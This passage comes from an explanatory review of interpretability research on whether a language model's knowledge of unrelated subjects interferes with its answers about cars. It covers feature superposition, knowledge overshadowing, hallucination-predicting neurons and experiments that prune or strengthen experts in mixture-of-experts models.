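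The choice of groups probably matters more. Code and Chinese, which also stood apart in the Houston test, make up three of the nine groups here. Chat is more a style of writing than a subject. Only mathematics and medicine resemble the Houston subjects. The researchers left law and finance out of the comparison of neuron sets, but those would have been the most informative groups for the car industry, which shares its ordinary English vocabulary with them.

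Differences in vocabulary don't fully account for the sets. The researchers repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in all nine groups. Only 6 to 11 kinds of token qualified, and many were probably punctuation marks, since they had to occur in Chinese texts and code as well. The gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74 to 91% of its original size. So a comma in a medical text relies on different neurons from a comma in a mathematical one, presumably because attention has already added information about the surrounding text to its vector. This doesn't refute the Houston explanation, which is about how different tokens shape a model during training.

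The architecture may also contribute. A router can keep whole blocks of neurons out of a computation, whereas every neuron in a dense layer can respond to every token. Herbst and colleagues compared the two designs using probes that could read only a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough to detect a concept in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually needed several. Their 58 concepts were things like parts of speech, fractions in LaTeX and capital letters, so the result doesn't extend to subjects. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, and inneratom-ai found that sorting tokens this way can make neurons look more selective than they are.

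Onami and colleagues found subject-specific damage in dense models, which have no router, after setting aside the units that ranked highly for every test, so such damage doesn't require a router. The importance score also works for a dense model if every routing weight is set to 1. Applying the score to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, with the same texts on cars, aviation and law, would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

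## Can knowledge of other subjects disturb an answer about cars?

Knowledge of other subjects can disturb an answer about cars, but only while that knowledge is active. What a model has learned about kidney disease does almost no harm to an answer about gearboxes unless the question activates it. The clearest errors come from knowledge related to the question, such as a better-known answer or facts about something with the same name.

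### How active features leak into one another

Suppose the vector $h$ at some token is a sum of features. Feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is inactive. A later layer can measure feature $j$, for example "gearbox", by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction:

$$w_j\cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i\neq j} f_i\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

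The layer needs only $f_j$. The rest is interference, which consists of each other active feature's strength multiplied by its overlap with "gearbox". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the layer may read along a direction other than the feature's own and part of the vector may belong to no feature.

An inactive feature, like an inactive neuron, adds nothing to the reading of "gearbox", however much it overlaps with that feature. A model could store a million medical features without disturbing the reading in a text that activates none of them.

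Other active features disturb the reading only slightly if their directions are unrelated. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts that overlaps also shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions when a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically $\sqrt{50}/64$, or about 0.11, compared with 1 from "gearbox" itself.

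A layer can filter out most of this noise with a threshold. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 from the reading and turns any negative result into zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, an inactive "gearbox" feature will seldom get through:

| Other active features | Typical interference | Chance of a false "gearbox" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 in a million |
| 100 | 0.16 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12 in 1,000 |

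The filter also shrinks real signals, as Shi and colleagues point out. Here it reduces an active "gearbox" from 1 to 0.5. In the table, a threshold that works well for 50 active features works much less well for 200.

Two features can even share a single dimension if the layer that reads them applies a threshold. In an example from the survey, one feature adds 1 to a number and the other subtracts 1, so a layer can recover the first from the positive part and the second from the negative part. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens in one text in 10,000 if "gearbox" and "kidney" each occur independently in one text in 100. A linear probe, which has no threshold, does much worse because it can account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the two are. It can therefore miss a feature that the model's layers can easily recover.

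### Does it matter how much else the model knows?

The number of stored features matters indirectly, because it limits how far apart their directions can be. Shi and colleagues give the classical bound. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ larger than $m$,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m}.$$

Dividing by the number of pairs, $d(d-1)$, and taking the square root gives the smallest typical overlap any arrangement can achieve. With 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0153 for 100,000 features and 0.0156 for a million. Storing ten times as many features therefore raises it by only about 2%. Random directions are close to the best arrangement, so training a model without any medical text would hardly make "gearbox" easier to detect.

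This is an average, and some pairs may overlap much more. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* notes that the best-spaced arrangements fit only a limited number of directions, around $m^2/2$ in one ideal case. That would be about 8.4 million in this example, and if the model had more features than that, some would have to overlap more.

### Related features overlap more

The directions of related features aren't random. Suppose ten other car features, such as "clutch" and "engine", are active at strength 1 and each has an overlap of 0.3 with "gearbox". Their interference adds up to 3, three times the signal, because all the contributions have the same sign. With these invented numbers, most of the interference with "gearbox" would come from other car features and hardly any from medicine. A layer could reduce the interference by reading along a direction that cancels out what the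 car features have in common.

Training may also allow larger overlaps between subjects that never appear together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. Each example activated two features from one set and none from the other. The effective connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense, because an overlap between two features does no harm if they are never active together.

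If real models do the same, interference should be worst in texts that combine subjects that rarely appear together. In a sonnet about a gearbox, a "sonnet" feature with an overlap of −0.8 would reduce the reading for "gearbox" from 1 to 0.2, which is below the threshold. Language models have no obvious trouble writing such a poem, so either their overlaps are smaller than this or later layers correct for the interference.

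Related features can also help one another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each input was a list showing which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", occurred in a Wikipedia passage. The autoencoders compressed this list into far fewer numbers, so the words had to share dimensions.

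The word "Beatles" was almost impossible to recover when it was the only word in the input. The autoencoder did better in real passages, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised the reading for "Beatles". The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". By analogy, "Wolfsburg" and "hatchback" might help a model represent "Volkswagen".

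This kind of help can also cause false readings. A passage about a rival's hatchback plant near Wolfsburg would raise the reading for "Volkswagen" even if the company had nothing to do with it. The autoencoders used a threshold to suppress such errors. Prieto and colleagues also found that words clustered by meaning when the compression was strong or when training penalised large weights, as training for language models commonly does. Related concepts may therefore lie near each other in activation space partly because this interference is useful. However, the autoencoders only had to reproduce their input, not predict what comes next as a language model does.

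### How much harm does interference do in a trained model?

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the damage in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated how strongly each token, position and feature directly affects each feature and each possible next token. They call these connections, about 331 million in total, virtual weights because the model doesn't store them separately. The researchers calculated them by multiplying the model's matrices together.

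Some of these connections make no sense. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection arises because the tokens share 256 dimensions, so the model cannot set each connection separately. If it could, it would presumably not have learned this one.

A large connection of this kind may still do little. Turner and colleagues measured how much each one changes the model's predictions by estimating

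$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the amounts that the connection adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, $p$ holds the model's probabilities for them, and the average runs over many texts $x$. The variance is weighted by probability, so a change to the score of a very unlikely token hardly counts.

The effect of interference therefore depends on whether it favours words from a near or a distant subject. Suppose it raises a word's score by 2. A word with a probability of 25% would rise to 71%, but a word with a probability of 0.01% would rise only to 0.07%. After "The company that makes the Golf is", a push towards "kidney" would be harmless, while an equally strong push towards "Opel" could change the answer.

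The measurements are consistent with this. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect, the model's loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. They also removed connections one at a time to see which ones helped. In a random sample of 7,765, about 48% helped by lowering the loss on average, 13% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so seem to do harm, though some of these estimates may be noise. But the connections with the greatest effect were nearly all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most helpful one had at least ten times the effect of the most harmful one.

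Training seems to remove the most harmful interference and leave the rest. The experiment examined tokens and features rather than subjects, and in only one layer. In a model with 32 layers, small errors could accumulate, or later layers could correct them.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce the overlap in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a sparse autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that everything the model computed had to pass through at most 20 active features per token. They trained this autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions and then adapted the rest of the model to it, using mathematics problems. For comparison, they did the same without the penalty.

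The models with less overlap were not significantly better at mathematics. If interference between features often caused wrong answers, one would expect some improvement. The evidence is limited because the overlap changed in only one layer, and even the comparison model could use only 20 features per token, which already keeps interference low.

Less overlap did make it easier to change one thing at a time. In 3,960 test cases, the researchers replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another's. The new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% of the time without a penalty. The strictest penalty also kept the rest of the text slightly closer to the original, but two milder penalties made it differ more than no penalty did. Less overlap therefore helps people who edit a model's activations more clearly than it helps people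 who ask the model questions.

### Names that belong to two subjects

A question about cars can also activate knowledge of another subject directly. Jaguar is an animal as well as a car brand, Mercury is also a planet and a metal, and Lincoln is also a president and several cities. If "Lincoln" activates features for the president, the vector contains information about the president, so a threshold meant to filter out stray overlap will not remove it.

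Word order should affect how well a model can resolve an ambiguous name. In "The carmaker Lincoln is based in", "carmaker" can settle the meaning early, as "company that makes" can for "Golf". In "Lincoln's best-selling car is", "car" comes after the name, so attention at "Lincoln" can't use it. The vector at "Lincoln" may therefore collect attributes of the president, the city and the carmaker, and the model then has to select the relevant ones at a later token.

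Early neurons might not separate the meanings either. If "Lincoln" has a single neuron for all its meanings, as "Madrid" seems to have for the city and the football club, that neuron could give access to everything the model knows under the name. One could test this by asking the same questions about Lincoln, Mercury and Jaguar with the word "car" before or after the name, and recording which attributes appear at each token. If the model selects the relevant meaning late, features for presidents and planets should be active at the name even when the model answers correctly.

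### When a common answer displaces the right one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied a related error, which they call knowledge overshadowing. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" had too little influence on the answer. The model had combined parts of true statements into a false one.

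If a model's training data contain many texts about famous sports cars made in Italy, the model might complete "A famous sports car made in Romania is" with "Ferrari", as though the prompt didn't mention Romania.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of statements that share most of their words, $X$, but differ in a distinguishing part. The common statements contain $x_a$ and lead to the answer $Y_a$, while the rare ones contain $x_b$ and lead to $Y_b$. The relative hallucination rate is

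$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X, x_a)}.$$

$R$ is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong, divided by how often it gives it when it is right. If a model says "Ferrari" in 45% of the Romanian cases and 90% of the Italian ones, $R$ is 0.5.

They trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each one occurred. The rate followed the same kind of curve for three quantities:

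$$R=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

$P$ is the number of common statements for each rare one. $L$ is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. $S$ is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants. When Zhang and colleagues used these curves to predict the error rates of models they had fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate.

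As an example with invented numbers, if $R$ is 0.3 when Italian sports cars are ten times as common as Romanian ones and 0.6 when they are 100 times as common, the law predicts 0.9 at 1,000 times and 1.2 at 10,000 times. A value of 1.2 is impossible if the model reliably gives the common answer where it is correct, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. The experiments tested ratios only up to 100 to 1, and the ratios for many facts about cars are probably much higher.

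The law predicts fewer mix-ups between things that share a name if the prompt describes the one meant, because the description lowers the length term, $L$. If only one of a prompt's eight tokens distinguishes the carmaker Lincoln from the president, $L$ is 8. If four more tokens describe the carmaker, five of the twelve tokens distinguish it, and $L$ falls to 2.4. Zhang and colleagues didn't test names like these.

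An overshadowed model can still have the knowledge it needs to answer correctly, even though a more common association outweighs it. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the neglected word, such as "Romania" in the sports car prompt, then favoured the answers that became more likely when the word was there. On a test of overshadowed facts, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 21.6% to 49.5% with no further training.

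Overshadowing depends on shared words, so the competing knowledge usually comes from the same subject or a closely related one. Knowledge of famous cars is more likely to disturb an answer about a rare car than knowledge of kidney disease is. Ambiguous names are the exception, because two distant subjects can share one.

### Do larger models make this mistake more often?

According to the law, common knowledge overshadows rare knowledge more in larger models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger models' stronger tendency to compress what they learn into general patterns. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked the error during training and found that its relationship to model size was more complicated.

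The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on similar artificial statements. In many of the runs, the relative error rate rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. The error appeared and disappeared earlier in the larger models. Which of two model sizes has the higher error rate can therefore depend on when in training they are compared.

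Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the rare statements' changing share of the loss. At first, the common statements cause most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model on those. As the model learns them, the rare statements cause a growing share of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct the model's errors on them.

Huang and colleagues also found that the errors ended sooner when the ratio of common to rare statements was higher. They say this is because the total amount of data was fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to memorise. That would explain why the result seems to contradict the law's first term. It doesn't mean that a rare car is easier to remember when other cars are more famous.

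As the error rate fell, attention heads in the part of the model that Huang and colleagues had identified as important for the answer began to concentrate on the distinguishing token. When the errors increased, some of these heads stopped doing so. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed information about this token to the feed-forward layer, and at that point the right answer became more likely than the wrong one. In the sports car example, the model would need a head that concentrates on "Romania".

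The models in this experiment trained repeatedly on the same small dataset until they had learned every rare statement. A large language model usually sees most of its training texts only a few times. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in such models because training ends before they have fully learned the rare facts. If so, a larger model trained on more text may stop making the mistake about moderately rare cars but still make it about the rarest ones.

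### Irrelevant sentences

Adding a sentence about kidneys to a question about cars is a different kind of disturbance, because it puts the other subject into the prompt. If the model then answers wrongly, the kidney features might have interfered with how it reads the car features, attention might have drawn on the wrong sentence, or the model might have treated the added sentence as a clue, since people rarely include a sentence for no reason.

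Interference is probably the smallest of these effects. The features for kidneys are mainly active in the vectors of the words about kidneys, and they reach the vectors of the words about cars only through attention. Even if the extra sentence doubled the number of active features at the final token from 50 to 100, typical interference would rise only from 0.11 to 0.16. A feature slightly below the threshold might then cross it, but most readings would stay on the same side of the threshold.

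Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model answered wrongly when the prompt contained more text. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a living cat is put in a box and may or may not survive. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about a version in which the cat was already dead when it was put in the box. When a short prompt asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened, the model correctly answered 0%. When the prompt also listed the other contents of the box, it answered 50%, as if the cat had been alive at the start.

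Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the longer text around the word "dead". But the longer prompt also resembled the famous version more closely, so either length or familiarity could explain the error. The example is also only one question put to one model, and the added text wasn't off-topic, since it described the same box.

An experiment could separate the effect of context from leakage between stored subjects. It would add one of three kinds of sentence, all the same length, to the same car questions. One kind would be about kidneys, one about a different car, and one about no clear subject. If all three reduced accuracy equally, the extra text would be the problem. If the sentence about the other car reduced it most, that would suggest that similar facts compete. A second experiment would leave the prompt unchanged and add the kidney features directly to the model's activations.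 Any loss of accuracy would then have to come from those features, since there would be no extra words for the model to attend to or misinterpret.

### Holding an off-topic feature on by force

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of its model Claude in which researchers had fixed the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a very high strength. Golden Gate Claude, as the company called it, brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. A question about cars would normally leave this feature inactive, but once the researchers held it on, it influenced nearly everything the model wrote.

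Overlap between directions is unlikely to be the main reason. A feature with ten times the normal strength and an overlap of 0.016 adds only about 0.16 to the reading of "gearbox". More likely, later layers processed the bridge feature correctly, as a sign that the bridge was relevant to every conversation. The demonstration shows how strongly an active feature can affect answers, but not that knowledge of bridges disturbs answers about cars when nobody interferes with the model.

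A forced feature doesn't always spoil an answer. Miller and colleagues gave the model a problem about a man called Mike who writes letters to friends. Wherever the feature for "Mike" was active, they replaced it with one for aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still calculated the correct number of pages, 624. They acknowledge that the name has no bearing on the arithmetic. Replacing a feature for one of the quantities in the problem would have been a much harder test.

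### Do wrong answers in different subjects have the same source?

If a model had one general mechanism for making things up, the same neurons should signal a made-up answer in every subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tested this in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgments and security flaws in code.

For each subject, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from neuron activations whether the model's answer would be wrong, using a training method that forced the classifier to rely on few neurons. They then tested each classifier on the other subjects. Its score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

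Detectors of wrong answers scored an average of 0.783 on new questions from the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. Law and science were a partial exception: detectors trained on either one scored about 0.7 on the other. A detector trained on general knowledge would therefore probably be of little use for questions about cars.

Whether errors about different subjects arise in different places inside the model is less clear. When the researchers retrained the classifiers with different random seeds, two classifiers for the same subject shared only about 47% of the neurons that either used. Because the neurons vary this much within one subject, a difference between those for law and those for finance is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

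Some classifiers did worse than guessing on other subjects. In one model, the classifier for code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, so the signs of a wrong answer about code were signs of a right answer about morals. The researchers interpret this as active interference, but a simpler explanation is possible. Both tests have two possible answers. If the model's "yes" is usually wrong about code and usually right about morals, a neuron that merely signals "yes" would produce the same reversal.

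The finance questions ask whether a piece of financial news is positive, negative or neutral. A wrong answer is a misjudgment rather than an invented fact, so the results may not apply to a model that names the wrong maker of the Golf.

The researchers also changed the activations of the predictive neurons in three of the models. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them had a similarly small effect. Neither effect was statistically significant. These neurons can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong, but there is no sign that they cause the error.

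Besides separate storage and different kinds of reasoning, the study gives a third possible explanation for its results, which is that the model's confidence may match its accuracy better in some subjects than in others. Its data are not enough to distinguish between the three, and none of them requires knowledge of one subject to disturb answers about another.

To test this for cars, researchers would have to compare a model's right and wrong answers to similar questions and see which unrelated features are more active before the wrong ones. For example, if features for Abraham Lincoln were unusually active whenever the model got a fact about the carmaker Lincoln wrong, researchers could suppress those features and check whether the model then gave the right answer.

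## Do answers improve when off-topic parts are switched off?

Switching off parts of a model sometimes raises its scores on a subject, but more often the scores stay about the same or fall slightly. No study has shown that the increases come from suppressing other subjects.

If stored knowledge of kidneys or contract law interfered with answers about cars, a model without that knowledge should do better on car questions than the intact model. The gain should be larger than the gain from switching off randomly chosen parts, because almost any change to a model moves its scores a little. It also shouldn't depend on settings that researchers chose using the test questions, which would amount to extra tuning. Unchanged accuracy would show only that the model didn't need the missing parts for these questions, not that they had interfered.

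Mixture-of-experts models suit this test because researchers can delete whole experts. But the router already leaves most of them out. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it selects eight of the 256 experts in each layer for each token. Deleting an expert matters only where the router would have selected it, and the router then replaces it with the next-highest-scoring expert. Accuracy can rise only if the replacement does better than the deleted expert.

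### Deleting the experts of another subject

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, came closest to the direct test. They used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. For mathematics, programming and science, they ranked each layer's experts by the total routing weight they received. They then deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject but not for the others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

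| Experts deleted | Mathematics test | Science test | Programming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −9.8 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| Science | +2.3 | −11.8 | −2.3 |
| Programming | +1.6 | +0.8 | −7.6 |

(The paper prints the last figure as −6.64, but the two scores behind it differ by 7.64.)

The damage falls mainly on the subject whose experts are missing, a much cleaner separation than the Houston test found for school subjects in dense models. The other six figures show whether off-topic experts disturb the answers. Four are positive and two negative, and they average about +0.4. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than either gain in that column. If the science experts had been disturbing the mathematics, the effect was too small to see here. Dong and colleagues didn't delete random experts for comparison in this experiment.

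### How much can go?

For practical use, Dong and colleagues developed a method that needs only 25 example questions, together with the model's own answers. Each expert in a layer gets the score

$$I = \sum_t g_t\,\lVert E(x_t)\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(x_t,\tilde x_t)\big),$$

where $g_t$ is its routing weight at token $t$, $E(x_t)$ its output, and $\tilde x_t$ the token's vector after all the chosen experts have added to it. An expert scores highly if it contributes a lot at tokens where the experts together turn the vector in a new direction. The method keeps the top half and deletes the rest.

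Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned two newer models for programming, using similar scores and about 2,000 examples. In both studies, half the experts could go with little loss, as long as researchers chose them carefully:

| Model and test | Intact | Half deleted by score | Half deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, medical exam | 92.7% | 91.7% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, finance exam | 82.1% | 78.8% | 0.0% |
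| DeepSeek-R1, competition mathematics | 77.1% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, HumanEval+ (programming) | 89.0% | 89.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7% | 89.0% | 14.2% |

The rises are too small to show improvement. Jha puts the Qwen model's change on HumanEval+ between −3.1 and +4.3 points with 95% confidence, and stresses that "unchanged" doesn't mean improved. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, the same pruned model lost a significant 4.5 points. The scoring rule that worked best on Qwen was also clearly worse than a simpler one on Gemma, so a rule that finds the dispensable experts in one model can fail in another.

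Pruning a model for one subject can make it worse at others. After Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, its score on the medical exam fell from 92.7% to 46.4%. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned four models for biomedicine and found that general abilities began to decline with the first deletions. GPT-OSS-20B, which has the fewest experts per layer, lost about a third of its general performance after an eighth of them were removed.

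Test scores can also miss damage within the subject. When Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted half the experts of Nemotron 3 Nano, the share of its research summaries containing unsupported claims rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, as judged by three other language models. Two standard measures of overlap with a reference text hardly changed. A model pruned to answer questions about cars could likewise pass a multiple-choice test and still invent details in a report on a recall.

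### A model made only of specialists

If each subject had its own region and the regions interfered with one another, a model would do best at programming by keeping the experts most specific to programming. To test this, Jha ranked each expert by its contribution on programming text divided by its contribution on general text.

In an invented example, expert A contributes 10 on car texts and 10 on other texts, a ratio of 1. Expert B contributes 0.2 on car texts and 0.05 on other texts, a ratio of 4. Ranking experts by this ratio means keeping B and deleting A, although A contributes fifty times as much on car texts.

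The Qwen model that kept the half of its experts with the highest ratios solved 20.1% of the HumanEval+ problems, fewer than models with randomly deleted experts solved on average. It tended to get stuck repeating itself. Jha attributes this to the loss of experts that handle what every kind of text needs, such as syntax and formatting. Using the ratio only to choose between experts with similar contributions produced a better model, but it still did worse than one pruned without the ratio.

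Yamaguchi and colleagues made a milder version of the same comparison. They deleted half of Qwen3.6's experts, choosing which to delete once with biomedical examples alone and once with biomedical and general examples together. Medical accuracy was almost the same (0.838 and 0.833), while the score on general tests rose from 0.689 to 0.915 with the mixed examples. Keeping experts for other subjects therefore did not measurably harm the medical answers. The purely biomedical choice looked better only when they deleted three quarters of the experts (0.665 against 0.563). With so few experts left, each general expert kept takes the place of a medical one, so the lower score comes from losing medical experts rather than from interference by general ones. The results varied widely between runs.

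### Why scores sometimes rise anyway

Some pruned models beat the originals by more than a point or two. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that one version of Qwen3.6 reached 106.8% of its original medical accuracy with half its experts. They compared many combinations of model, method and amount of pruning, so the best result would probably look good by luck alone. Dong and colleagues cut DeepSeek-V3 to a quarter of its experts, and its score on the finance exam rose from 64.2% to 72.5%. They suggest that deleting irrelevant experts helped the model use its knowledge of finance, but their other results don't fit this explanation. With half its experts, the model scored 63.6% when they were chosen for finance and 72.3% when they were chosen for all the test subjects together.

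He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, removed half the neurons inside the models' experts, keeping those whose weights had the largest effect on the loss for example problems. This raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, from 76.7% to 91.3%. About 20% of the intact model's answers either gave a number without any working or repeated the question in garbled form. After pruning, these answers disappeared, and the share with complete working rose from 71.5% to 98.2%.

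On two sets of exam questions in Chinese, the intact model often copied out the text of an option instead of giving its letter. After pruning, it did this less often and its scores rose by two to four points. He and colleagues conclude that none of these gains reflect added capability. On MMLU, where the intact model made fewer formatting errors, the same pruning lowered its score from 59.3% to 49.0%.

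He and colleagues' explanation, that pruning helped the model finish its reasoning, works less well for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. After pruning, it solved 18 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, up from 10, but its share of complete solutions rose only from 75.0% to 82.5%. That 7.5-point rise can't account for most of the 27-point gain in correct answers. With only 30 problems, chance may account for some of the gain.

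They also show that a single random control can be unreliable. They twice deleted half the experts of the small Qwen model at random. On eight tests of common sense, the first version averaged 9.1% and the second 27.5%. On one yes-or-no test, they scored 12% and 59%. Comparing a carefully pruned model only with the first version would make the pruning look very effective.

An older method, LASER, also raised accuracy by taking something away. Pratyusha Sharma and others introduced it in 2023. It splits a weight matrix into components ordered by size and deletes all but the largest:

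$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad r<n .$$

Deleting components from one well-chosen matrix in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. Lei Chen, Joan Bruna and Alberto Bietti later suggested that this helps because the deleted components push the model towards words that are common in any context, such as "the" after a preposition. Balogh saw something similar in GPT-2 Small, where the right answer became more likely without the neurons that favour common words. In a question about the Golf, such a component would favour a common word over "Volkswagen", but it is not specific to another subject such as medicine or law.

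### Turning a subject's experts up

Researchers can also leave every expert in place and strengthen the ones that seem to belong to the subject. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude that such experts do exist. They tested ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. Tripling the routing weight of just one expert per model improved all ten models' performance in mathematics, with reported gains of 3% to 45%.

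To find the experts, they run the model on questions about a subject and estimate how strongly each token influences the loss. They call the most influential 15 to 50% of tokens "domain-specific" and the rest "common". The score of expert $e$ for subject $D$ is

$$g(e)=P(e\mid D)\,\big[P(S\mid e)-P(C\mid e)\big].$$

$P(e\mid D)$ is how often the router picks expert $e$ for questions on the subject. $P(S\mid e)$ and $P(C\mid e)$ are the shares of that expert's tokens that are domain-specific and common, respectively. The method, DSMoE, multiplies the routing weights of the top experts by a constant, usually between 2 and 5.

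This score does not compare one subject with another. The influential tokens in a car question may be "which", "not" or a number, and an expert that handles such tokens may do the same in questions about law. The formula can also give higher scores to experts that receive very few tokens. Suppose 15% of all tokens count as domain-specific. An expert that receives 20% of all tokens, 40% of them domain-specific, scores 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04. An expert that receives 0.1% of all tokens, 15% of them domain-specific, scores 0.001 × (0.15 − 0.85) = −0.0007 and ranks higher.

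On four subjects from MMLU-Pro, DSMoE raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points in three models and by 14.5 points in GPT-OSS-120B. Do and colleagues found that it usually did better than light fine-tuning and RICE, a method that strengthens experts linked to reasoning. But they report no run that strengthened random experts, so the gains can't be attributed to choosing experts by subject.

Their own figures give reason for doubt. The largest gain was in chemistry, where GPT-OSS-120B went from 50.2% to 79.2%, but RICE raised the same model to 78.0% and fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%. Since three such different methods reached similar scores, the intact model most likely had a simple problem that any of them could fix, such as unfinished answers.

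The other reason comes from their search for good settings, which used GPT-OSS-20B and biology:

| Change to the supposed biology experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.4% |
| Top 5 strengthened | 73.6% |
| Top 10 strengthened | 73.3% |
| Top 20 strengthened (weights × 5) | 78.7% |
| Top 50 strengthened | 74.1% |
| Top 20 strengthened more (weights × 10) | 77.0% |
| Top 20 weakened (weights × 0.1) | 77.0% |

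Weakening the twenty "biology experts" to a tenth of their weight helped exactly as much as strengthening them tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they hold the model's knowledge of biology. The best setting scored 78.7%, the same figure reported in the main comparison, so Do and colleagues seem to have chosen it using the questions that determined the final score. They recommend strengthening about 1% of a model's experts. That would be about eight of the 768 in GPT-OSS-20B, but strengthening either five or ten made the model perform worse.

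Experts found with MMLU-Pro also helped on other tests of the same subjects, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of these gains come from very few questions. The biology scores are nearly all multiples of one nineteenth, so a gain of 5.3 points is one question. Gains of 13.3 points on two mathematics competitions were four problems each. GPT-OSS-20B's rise from 47.4% to 84.2% in biology is seven more correct answers, which is harder to dismiss, though it could again come from the model finishing more of its answers.

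### Do models with more specialised neurons know more?

Perhaps the disturbance happens during training, and models that keep their knowledge in more separate neurons answer better. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared twenty open models on 525 Wikipedia concepts, such as Barack Obama and *The Lord of the Rings*, with ten multiple-choice questions on each.

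For each concept, they looked for neurons whose average activation differed most between its ten questions and 50 unrelated ones. They set the top 10 to 50% of neurons to zero in every layer except the first five, and calculated

$$\mathrm{PSS}=\frac{\lvert A_{\text{unrelated}}-A_{\text{concept}}\rvert}{A_{\text{before}}},$$

where the $A$s are accuracies and PSS stands for parameter specialisation score. If a model gets 80% before, then 70% on unrelated questions and 50% on the concept, its PSS is 0.25. Across the twenty models, PSS and accuracy had a correlation of 0.92.

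Some of that correlation is built into the measure. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. A model that starts at 30% can lose only 5 points before its accuracy falls to chance, so its PSS can hardly exceed 0.17, however specialised its neurons are. A model that starts at 80% could reach 0.69. Like Chen and colleagues, Hong and colleagues tested the neurons on the same questions they had used to choose them.

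To look for a cause, they trained two models further on web pages about ten of the concepts. They updated either all neurons, only those most active for the concept, only the remaining ones, or an equal number of random ones:

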